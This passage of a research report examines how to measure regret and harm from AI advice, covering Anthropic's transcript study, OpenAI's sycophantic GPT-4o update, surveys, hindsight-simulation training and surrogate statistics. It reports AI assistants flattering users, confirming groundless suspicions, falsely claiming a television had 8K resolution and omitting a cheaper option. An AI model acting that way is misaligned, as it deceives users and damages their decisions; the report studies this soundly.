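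The reported rates also may not be a true lower bound. Unreported regret makes them too low, but false alarms would make them too high, and the study can't show how many there were. Most people probably never report back, so the true rate of regret is very likely higher than 0.018%, but transcripts alone can't show how much higher.

### How users rated these conversations

When Claude.ai users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they share the conversation with Anthropic, which keeps it longer than other chats. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

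| What Opus found in the conversation | Thumbs-up rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it | Much lower |

The rows in the table describe different conversations, mostly with different people, so they don't show whether individual users liked the advice, acted on it and then changed their minds. Anthropic describes a gap between how people see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. To see individual users change their minds, researchers would need both an immediate and a later rating from the same person, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click provides only one.

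The last two rows also follow partly from the definitions. Opus looked for expressions of regret, and people who have just told Claude that it ruined their relationship are unlikely to click thumbs-up. One sign of a false belief was a statement like "thanks for opening my eyes", and a user grateful enough to write that is likely to click thumbs-up. The ratings support Opus's judgment of how these users felt, but they are not separate evidence of how the advice turned out.

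The first row is more informative, because a conversation could have this potential without the user expressing any feelings about it. But Opus gave higher scores when users accepted what Claude told them without objecting, and such users are probably easier to please. The data also can't show whether the same people would have preferred a franker answer. Finding that out would take experiments that vary how flattering the advice is.

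For a developer, the false beliefs are the most worrying result. Thumbs-down clicks might reveal the man who regrets his text message, but not a woman who is still grateful after leaving her husband because Claude confirmed a groundless suspicion. A survey a year later might also miss her, because her satisfaction would depend on that false belief.

Rated conversations are also a poor guide to how common these problems are. Opus found signs of an adopted false belief in about 1% of those from August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in the random sample from December. Some of that difference may reflect real change, since the rate among rated conversations rose sharply from June to August and later fell. But people are also more likely to rate a conversation that affected them strongly. The researchers could not tell whether the changes over time came from the models, the users or the kinds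 of conversation people chose to rate.

### The GPT-4o update and short-term feedback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, shows that a model can become sycophantic when its developer relies on immediate ratings.

According to OpenAI, the release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its automated tests before the release had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

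OpenAI describes short-term feedback as a major cause of the flattery, but not the only one. It writes that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can also favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

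The episode lasted less than a week, so OpenAI noticed the flattery long before most users could have learned how their decisions turned out. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Some of them may have resigned or sent an angry message that weekend because the model encouraged them, but OpenAI doesn't mention any attempt to find out in either of its accounts. The company promised to hold back future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

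OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

Training on ratings does not always encourage flattery, however. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 conversations in which the user invites a disempowering answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and the reward model picked the best from increasingly large sets of them. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them. The reward model therefore did not clearly share the preference for such answers seen in users' thumbs-up ratings, but it did not counteract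 that preference either.

### Asking people whether they regret it

A survey can reach people who never went back to the chatbot. SuperJob, a Russian recruitment website, surveyed 1,600 people in April 2026 for the state news agency RIA Novosti, which reported the results in *Опрос показал, сколько россиян обращались к ИИ за личным советом*. Of those surveyed, 48% had at some point asked an AI system for advice about relationships, health, careers or psychology. They divided as follows:

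| What they did with the advice | Share of those who had asked |
|---|---|
| Followed it and did not regret it | 43% |
| Followed it and regretted it | 16% |
| Did not follow it | 26% |
| Found it hard to say | 15% |

The agency's headline finding was that one in six people who asked for advice regretted following it. The rate among the 59% who followed the advice is more useful, because people who ignored it couldn't regret following it. That rate is about 27% (16 out of 59). Among everyone surveyed, including those who had never asked for advice, it is about 8%. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be reported as the regret rate.

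According to Mail.ru, SuperJob surveyed only economically active people who had already used AI, so RIA Novosti's claim that almost half of Russians ask AI for personal advice is too broad. The 27% figure comes from roughly 450 people who had followed AI advice. If they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. Among those who had asked AI for advice, 18% of women and 14% of men reported regret, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

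pravda-nn.ru's *Нижегородцы рассказали, о чём советуются с нейросетями* reports a SuperJob survey in the city of Nizhny Novgorod with almost the same result. There, 60% of those who received advice followed it and 17% regretted doing so. The agreement suggests that the national figure was not a fluke. It can't show that the question measures regret well, since the same company ran both surveys.

The answers also don't show how serious the regret was. People had asked about debts and medical tests, but also about haircuts and motor oil, and someone who regretted a haircut could choose the same answer, "followed it and regretted it", as someone who regretted a medical test. SuperJob's published results don't include how long ago people had acted, or how often they regretted advice from friends or doctors, so they can't show that AI advice is worse. They also count regret only among those who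 followed the advice, though some of the 26% who ignored it may regret that.

### Asking about harm

In July 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain for the price-comparison site Uswitch, weighting the sample to represent the population. The survey was about harm rather than regret. Opinium asked the 837 people who had used AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were not sure.

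Uswitch reported in its headline that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million people in Britain. This figure comes from applying the survey's rate to all 55 million adults. About 190 people in the sample reported such harm, and the most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). Uswitch estimates that 1.3 million people have lost money this way, but that estimate is based on fewer than 50 respondents.

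The British and Russian questions measure different things. A person can be harmed without feeling regret, for example if they blame the chatbot and feel that anyone would have trusted it. The man who regrets his text message may feel that the words weren't his without thinking the advice was factually wrong. The British question also asks people to judge whether the advice was wrong once they know what happened, which can lead to outcome bias. Ruth's answer, for example, might well change from yes in her second year to no after five years.

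Survey estimates of losses from AI advice need caution. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 US adults, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. In Uswitch's survey, about 2.4% of all adults reported a financial loss from wrong AI advice of any kind. The countries and questions differ, but a gap that large is hard to explain. Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in early 2026, so if the 19% refers to all adults, nearly two in five chatbot users would have lost more than $100 this way. Perhaps Pearl.com asked only some of its respondents about losses.

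The companies that paid for these surveys may also have preferred certain answers. Pearl.com offers professional services, and Uswitch helps people compare deals, a task they might otherwise give a chatbot. Both companies benefit from reports that chatbots give bad advice, though that doesn't make the answers false. SuperJob has no obvious interest of this kind, but a news agency that commissions a survey wants a result worth reporting.

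### Why 16% and 0.018% can both be right

The share of Russian advice-seekers who regretted following AI advice is almost 900 times the share of Claude conversations with signs of regret, but the two figures could be consistent with each other.

First, SuperJob counted people, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Most conversations with Claude aren't about personal decisions. In a separate Anthropic study, people asked for guidance in only 6% of conversations. If all the regret in the December sample came from conversations like these, the rate among them would be 0.018% divided by 0.06, or 0.3%. People also have many conversations, and SuperJob asked whether they had *ever* regretted following advice. Someone with a 0.3% chance of regret each time would have about a 16% chance of at least one regret after 58 requests for advice, or roughly one a week for a year.

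Most people in the survey had probably asked for advice less often than that. The rest of the gap could come from regrets that people mention to a researcher but not to the chatbot. The table shows how common those regrets would have to be.

| Times a person has asked for advice | Chance of regret each time that would give 16% overall | Share of regrets that would have to appear in the chat |
|---|---|---|
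| 5 | 3.4% | About 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 1.7% | About 1 in 6 |
| 20 | 0.9% | About 1 in 3 |
| 58 | 0.3% | All of them |

Plausibly, only one person in eleven goes back to tell a chatbot that its advice was bad, and the true share may be much smaller. The calculation assumes that every request carries the same risk, and it combines Russian users of any AI system with users of Claude. It shows only that the figures are compatible, and either could still be inaccurate.

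The two studies also used different standards for regret. SuperJob's respondents could count any regret, however slight. Opus checked for regret only in conversations with at least moderate potential to distort the user's judgement, and counted it only if the user blamed Claude's influence. Someone who regretted buying the wrong motor oil on Claude's advice would count in a survey like SuperJob's but almost certainly not in the chat records.

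The measured rate also depends on which conversations a study includes. Anthropic reports that about 0.57% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle contained signs of regretted actions or adopted false beliefs, compared with less than 0.1% for most other topics. A developer could therefore lower the overall rate by including every request for computer code, while a critic could raise it by counting only conversations about relationships.

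Researchers could measure how much regret chat records miss by combining them with surveys. With users' permission, a developer could survey a random sample of people who had asked for advice some months earlier, then check their transcripts for signs of regret. If 200 of them said they regretted following the advice but only four had told the chatbot, the developer could estimate that about one regret in 50 appears in the records, at least for advice of that kind and age. It could use this estimate to interpret later counts, but it would have to repeat the survey from time to time because the share could change. For example, far more people would tell the assistant about their regret if it began asking how things had gone.

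## Simulating the consequences of advice

Following up with people takes months, and for a decision like Ruth's it may take years. Some researchers have instead tried using a computer to simulate the likely consequences of the advice, then judging the advice by those. One team simulated the result of a single purchase, a moment after the conversation. Another simulated whole adult lives spent following a chatbot's financial advice.

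### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when the rater judges a conversation in RLHF. Normally the rater does this as soon as the conversation ends. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the user first acts on the advice, a "world model" (a program that predicts what happens next) simulates the result, and then the rater judges the conversation.

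Their argument starts from what the user really gets out of the advice, the utility:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s(t), a(t); θ)

The sum runs from the end of the conversation to N steps later. At each step, s(t) is the state of the world and a(t) is what the user does. θ stands for the user's preferences, and r is how good the situation is for someone with those preferences. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

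Nobody knows U when the conversation ends. The user can only predict it, and Liang and colleagues call this prediction the foresight value. The hindsight value is the same average taken over the world model's beliefs:

Foresight value = average of U when s is drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of U when s is drawn from P(s | w)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and b is the probability the user then assigns to each state of the world. P is the probability the world model assigns to each state, given its own information w. The adviser's words affect z, and therefore b, but they can't affect w if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

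In the version of Ruth's choice where the start-up has only a 10% chance of success, leaving is worth 28 on average and staying is worth 50. Suppose she believes whatever the assistant tells her about the odds.

| What the assistant says | What Ruth does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has a 10% chance | Stays | 50 | 50 |
| The firm has a 90% chance | Leaves | 92 | 28 |

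Raising false hopes gains the assistant 42 points if developers train on the foresight value, but loses it 22 if they train on the hindsight value. Under the hindsight value, the conversation affects the score only through what Ruth does because of it.

This is a good argument about false hopes, but it leaves out other problems. Liang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no reason to deceive anyone. Such a model can still train the assistant to give bad advice. If it put the start-up's chances at 60%, leaving would seem to be worth 68, and the assistant would learn to recommend leaving to everyone in Ruth's position. The argument also treats the preferences θ as fixed, so an assistant could still gain by changing what Ruth wants, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues studied with influenceable reward functions. A rater who sees one simulated failure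 is prone to outcome and hindsight bias, so developers would need to average over many simulated futures.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings based on N steps of hindsight come close to ratings based on the entire future if N is large enough. The steps left out can change the comparison of two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) times the range of r. How quickly this bound shrinks as N grows depends on γ. If each month counts for 1% less than the month before, about 88% of the total weight lies beyond the first year and 54% beyond the fifth.

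### Training a shop assistant

The experiments used small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the world model. Each customer had one absolute requirement and saw three products, but only the assistant could see the products' features.

In one case the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Sets A and C both have 8K resolution, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Set B costs $1,010, but its description doesn't give the resolution. Liang and colleagues score the customer's choice from −1 to 1 and call the score the true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores about 0.77.

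To produce training data, the simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops and decided what to buy from each. In the ordinary version, it then picked the shop that had served it better. In the hindsight version, it learned whether its purchases met the requirement before picking. Each task used 10,000 of these comparisons for training. Calling the ordinary version "RLHF" is slightly loose, since a model rather than a person did the rating.

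With one standard training method, the Llama-2 assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for true utility. Customers were very satisfied, but most of them bought the wrong item. The assistant trained with hindsight averaged 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for true utility. When the researchers used the small assistant's own model to simulate the results, true utility was still 0.12. In the television case, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that set B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended set C.

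The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests unrelated to shopping, which checked for made-up statements, Llama-3's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant, based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people recruited online, assigning ten people per assistant to each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no further information. Everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and a return counted as regret.

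| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a developer who had only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest one. The later measures differed clearly between the assistants, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Immediate ratings were also related to true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not detectably among those who used the other. First impressions therefore seem to be somewhat informative when the adviser is honest.

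The result shows that an adviser can learn to please people while leaving them worse off, and that even a little information about consequences can correct this. It is much weaker evidence about decisions like Ruth's. The median participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, so "later" meant a minute or two. Nobody paid for a television or had to live with one. Participants could return it for free, whereas Ruth may not be able to get her old post back.

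The requirement was also a single feature that the researchers had assigned and could look up. A buyer who learned that the television lacked 8K resolution had an obvious reason to return it, so the regret rate mostly measures how often the chatbot misled people about a fact. The simulation didn't allow for buyers who got the right television but wished they had spent the money on a holiday, or who grew fond of the wrong one. The simulated results could be accurate because the researchers had written the product descriptions, but nobody has a similar description of what will happen to Ruth's start-up.

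There is also a gap concerning the people who bought nothing. If an assistant wrongly put them off a suitable product, they would not have blamed the assistant, because they never found out that the advice was wrong.

Liang and colleagues report a similar failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. During training, customers had learned only about the product they bought (the researchers call this partial hindsight), so the assistant was not penalized for failing to mention a better one. The customer in this case has calculated regret but no felt regret. The researchers also trained assistants with "oracle" hindsight, in which the customer learns about every option. That is easy to provide in a shop simulation,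 but for a career it would require simulating both the life Ruth chose and the one she didn't.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with a current model, or with a delay of weeks. Newer evidence supports the first half of the argument, that training on immediate judgements produces flattery. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four versions of Meta's Llama models in September 2025. They preferred the versions fine-tuned on earlier ratings, either their own or other users'. Those versions were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people rated more sycophantic conversations higher. But specific, concrete answers raised ratings about twice as much as sycophancy did, so immediate ratings also reflect some good qualities.

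### A lifetime of following financial advice

The consequences of financial advice are easier to simulate than those of advice on most other topics, because economists have long records of wages, unemployment and investment returns. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to simulate what would happen to people who followed advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year of their adult lives.

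They began by asking 1,000 US adults to write to an AI adviser, and kept 952 usable responses. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The descriptions averaged just 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount. Using such short, vague messages is a strength of the study, since an expert's carefully written question would have made the adviser look better than it is.

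The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Every simulated year has the same steps:

1. The program picks a message at random from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the answer into amounts to spend, save and put into each of four kinds of investment.
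4. The program draws that year's luck, including pay rises, job losses and investment returns, and works out what the person has at the start of the next year.

In the published example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380. GPT-5.2's advice comes to spending $44,378 and saving $17,845. After a year of rising markets, the person has $43,310 and is ready to ask for advice again.

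To say whether the advice is good, the researchers need a standard. They take theirs from life-cycle theory, the part of economics that deals with spreading spending over a lifetime. In simplified form, the best plan is the one with the highest expected value of

Σ β^t × c(t)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

where c(t) is spending in year t, β is how much a year's delay reduces the value of spending, and ρ is how strongly the person dislikes risk. Because extra spending is worth less to someone who already spends a lot, the best plan keeps spending fairly steady. People save while they earn and use their savings when they lose a job or retire. The researchers also compared the advice with what respondents said they did already, and with GPT-5.2's answers to a detailed "academic" prompt that gave all the relevant figures.

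The advice did well on the basics compared with respondents' actual behaviour. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, but virtually all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, while nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds. The simulated people held a smaller proportion of shares from about age 45, and they typically reached retirement with over a million dollars.

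The advice was worse when circumstances changed. After a job loss, income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, although people had savings for this purpose. In retirement, over 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, the level set by a popular rule of thumb, whereas almost everyone should withdraw more under the economic model. GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means selling some of the investments that have risen to restore the intended mix. The academic prompt improved the advice on spending but not on rebalancing. Reruns with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave very similar results.

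Choukhmane and colleagues summarise the excess saving by calculating the β a person would need for this advice to suit them, which is 1.034. Someone with that β would value spending in ten years about 40% more than the same spending today, which is hard to believe. With the academic prompt, the required β fell to 0.99.

### What the simulation replaces and what it assumes

The simulation replaces decades of follow-up. No trial could follow people from age 22 to 89, and by the end nobody would be using GPT-5.2. Unlike a follow-up study, the simulation also lets the researchers put the same people through the same job losses and market crashes under different advice, so differences in luck don't affect the comparison.

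The simulation assumes that people comply with the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues say they estimate the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. They suggest that a high savings target could be sensible if people usually fall short of their targets, though they don't test this. The simulation also simplifies by having GPT-5.2 start afresh each year. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended spending typically varied by about $3,220 (the median standard deviation), so a real person who asked twice might not know which answer to follow.

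The model's largest assumption is about the person's goals. Its formula for a good life contains only spending. Someone who wants to leave money to their children has a good reason to withdraw less than the model recommends, and someone who lies awake worrying about money may be happier with a million dollars they never touch. The model also can't account for Ruth's wish to buy a flat, because it doesn't include housing. Choukhmane and colleagues examined whether a wish to leave an inheritance could explain the high savings. Respondents rarely mentioned one, but they wrote only a few dozen words and may not have thought to include it.

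The same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether GPT-5.2 treated women unfairly. Messages written by women led to $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at 60 than messages written by men, mainly because it recommended putting less into stocks. To find out why, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a single year, the recommended share of diversified stocks was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labeled as women's than for men's messages labeled as men's. About 1 point of that gap came from what women wrote and 0.5 from the label alone. If the women wanted less risk, the difference due to what they wrote may be good advice. The difference due to the label is harder to defend, although Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that it could reflect reasonable guesses about life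 expectancy as well as bias, and that the field has no clear benchmark for such cases.

The study can approximate calculated regret, measured in the model's own terms, but not felt regret, because the simulated people have no feelings about their outcomes. Simulating felt regret would require some way to represent how a person looks back on the decision.

### Language models as the later self

Language models can simulate people, and researchers increasingly use them in place of survey respondents. A developer could describe Ruth to a model, have it simulate five years of her life, and ask whether she regrets leaving. The model would produce a fluent answer, but the real Ruth might answer differently.

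Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with 30 real people in ten scenarios. The model always preferred the same shop as most of the people, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed, and agreement was easier to reach because the customer's requirement was fixed, so there was usually a right answer.

In a harder test, Kirk and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each of their participants, using profiles and statements of values that the same people had written two years earlier. Both the real and the simulated people ranked the four assistants. Averaged over everyone, the simulated and real rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99, though across only four assistants. In one of the two versions of the test, the simulation swapped the top two assistants, which people had rated almost equally. A developer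 using simulation to choose between two similar versions of an assistant could get the same kind of error.

For individuals the match was poor.

| Who predicts a person's ranking | Agreement (Kendall's τ) | Favourite correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, shown the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
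| The person's own ratings, given in the same session | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. A τ of 0.11 means that roughly 56% of pairs are in the right order. The simulated Ruth would be only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying which of two assistants the real Ruth preferred on the same day.

The profiles were two years old, but their age was probably not the main problem. When Kirk and colleagues showed people their statements from 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92% said these still reflected their preferences. This is mildly encouraging for recording goals on the first day and using them later. But wanting a concise assistant is a different sort of preference from wanting to work at a hospital, and people had not had to live with the consequences of wanting a concise assistant.

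Simulated people also lose interest less often than real people do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. For customers who went on to pay, the simulated messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. For those who didn't, 13.5% of the simulated messages were resistant, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, and 40.1% seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 21.9%. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient reduced the interest in its messages overall, but the reduction was for the wrong customers.

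This matters for training on simulated consequences because advice affects outcomes through the user's decisions. If simulated users consider suggestions that real ones would ignore, pushy advice will look more effective than it is. In Chen's data, 75% of simulated customers were still weighing the offer after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones. Similarly, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, reports that models reliably imitated some stages of people's thinking but deviated systematically on the consequential decisions.

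Simulated people can also be less consistent than real people when asked the same question twice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a survey for comparison in which real people answered the same questions ten days apart and switched sides of the scale 8.1% of the time. Ordinary simulated people, played by a Qwen model, switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. A developer who simulated Ruth at three weeks and again at a year could easily mistake this noise for a real change in her view. The paper's improved method lowered the rate to 7.4%, but a realistic rate is not much use unless the method also predicts which people will change their answers.

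Models also make simulated people too alike. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) had six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 survey respondents from their profiles. The predictions largely kept the differences between richer and poorer groups but varied far less than the real answers. This is a serious fault when studying regret, because the cases that matter most are the extreme ones. If real satisfaction followed a bell curve with a mean of 7 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, about 7% of people would score below 4. A simulation that halved the spread would put only about one in 700 people there, which would make an assistant that occasionally did someone severe harm look safe.

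Better data may help. *LifeSentence* (2026) trained a language model on life histories from a large German household survey, which makes the model a more promising source of odds for someone like Ruth than a general chatbot. The researchers call it a prototype that would need more auditing before it is used to support individual decisions. It would also have to predict regret from a simulated history, and two people with the same history can differ in whether they regret it.

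Developers can check a simulated later rating because it is a surrogate, an early stand-in for a measurement they can eventually make. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) offers a suitable design. It builds simulated people from what members of a Dutch survey panel said before 2023, then compares the simulated answers with what the same members said afterwards. For AI advice, a developer could simulate the one-year verdicts of a thousand users on the day they ask for advice, store the predictions, and contact the users a year later. The comparison should include a simple baseline, such as predicting the average verdict for everyone. If the simulations are no more accurate than that baseline, the developer has learned nothing from them about individual users.

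## Estimating outcomes that are late, missing or never observable

Researchers can use a simulated verdict in place of one that has not arrived yet. Statisticians can also estimate late results from real people's early answers. Other methods cover people who never answer and results that nobody can observe, such as how Ruth would have fared at the hospital. All of these methods rely on assumptions that researchers often can't test with the data they have.

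### Early measurements in place of late ones

Cancer researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate, or early stand-in, for survival, which takes years to observe. A developer of an AI assistant might use the immediate rating, or a survey after three weeks, in place of satisfaction after a year.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that once we know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment a person received must not help us predict the outcome. Suppose two users give the same answers to a three-week survey, but one had the old version of an assistant and the other had the new one. Under Prentice's condition, we should expect them to be equally satisfied after a year. This would be true if the survey picked up everything the new version does for people.

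A single measurement seldom captures that much. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. They use two groups of people. For the experimental group, researchers know which version each person got and the early measurements, but not the later outcome. For an older group, they know the early measurements and the later outcome, but need not know which version people had. The surrogate index is the prediction they learn from the older group:

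Index(s, x) = average later outcome of people in the older group with early measurements s and background x

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If chance decided who got which version, the estimate is

Long-term effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

Suppose a developer has followed earlier users for a year and finds that their satisfaction at the end of it, from 0 to 10, is roughly 3 + 0.4 × (satisfaction at three weeks), plus 1 if they checked the main facts before deciding. In an experiment, a new version raises three-week satisfaction by 0.5 points and the share of people who check the main facts by 20 percentage points. Its estimated effect on satisfaction after a year is 0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 points.

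Besides random assignment and Prentice's condition, the method requires the two groups to be comparable, meaning that the same early measurements predict the same later outcomes in both. If the older group changed jobs in a boom and the new one in a recession, the formula will overestimate how well the new group fares.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. The researchers set aside the later records and tried to predict this figure from the early ones, using 13,725 people in three other places as the older group. They compared the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will last.

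| Early data used | Estimate if the effect so far lasts | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simpler method's estimate at 18 months was nearly double the true effect. The surrogate index was close by then, but with only three months of data its estimate was much too low. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reports success with a surrogate index, this time for customers' spending. From the second month on, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

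Both teams could check their estimates because they also had the late outcomes. Athey and colleagues prove that without late outcomes, no test can show whether the conditions hold. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies of the same kind. To build one for AI advice, researchers would first have to follow users for the full period, probably separately for career, health and relationship advice.

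### A good predictor that gives the wrong answer

Thumbs-up clicks can fail as a surrogate for later satisfaction when an assistant becomes more flattering. Suppose people ask an assistant about quarrels and, a year later, rate how satisfied they are with how they handled them. The developer finds that users of the old version who clicked thumbs-up were more satisfied a year later than those who didn't. It then tests a more flattering version, which gets more thumbs-up clicks but discourages some people from apologising when they should.

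| | Thumbs-up | Later satisfaction after a thumbs-up | Later satisfaction after a thumbs-down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 7 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Flattering version, as predicted | 80% | 7 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Flattering version, in fact | 80% | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |

The developer expects a gain of 0.4 points, but users lose 0.4 points. Yet the thumbs-up predicts satisfaction well within each version, since people who click it end up more satisfied than people who don't. Collecting more data from the old version's users would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

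Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. A better surrogate must go with a better outcome, the treatment must improve the surrogate, and among people with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The flattering version meets the first two but fails the third, because its thumbs-up users average 6 while the old version's average 7.

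*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) explains that the problem usually arises when researchers measure both the surrogate and the outcome in one study, then only the surrogate in the next. A developer is in this position with every release if it checks thumbs-up clicks against later ratings for one model, then judges the next model by clicks alone.

A surrogate can also mislead because users differ in temperament. A cheerful person may give high ratings to the advice on the day and to their life a year later, whatever the advice was. The link between the two ratings then partly reflects temperament, which a new version of the assistant won't change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind make surrogates overstate long-term effects, and can even hide a loss.

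Athey and colleagues work out how large the error can be when Prentice's condition fails. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit and researchers assume nothing else, they can't rule out any answer. If the two groups are comparable and researchers assume that the version makes a difference of at most c points between people with the same early measurements, the estimate is wrong by at most c points. Researchers have to get c from another source because it can't be calculated from the early data.

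Adding surrogates (short-term measures used to predict long-term outcomes) that flattery doesn't raise would improve the estimates. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product, so a researcher who counts only clicks will overestimate sales. Also measuring the time people then spend on the seller's website reduces the error. When a user has asked for advice about a quarrel, the developer could ask three weeks later whether the two people are on speaking terms.

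### What recommendation services have found

Companies that recommend videos, music and posts have far more experience with surrogates than developers of AI assistants do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from such companies. These companies' experiments typically last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year.

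The experts agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also found that an elaborate index often estimates a long-term outcome little better than the early value of the same outcome, such as using first-week visits to estimate visits over six months.

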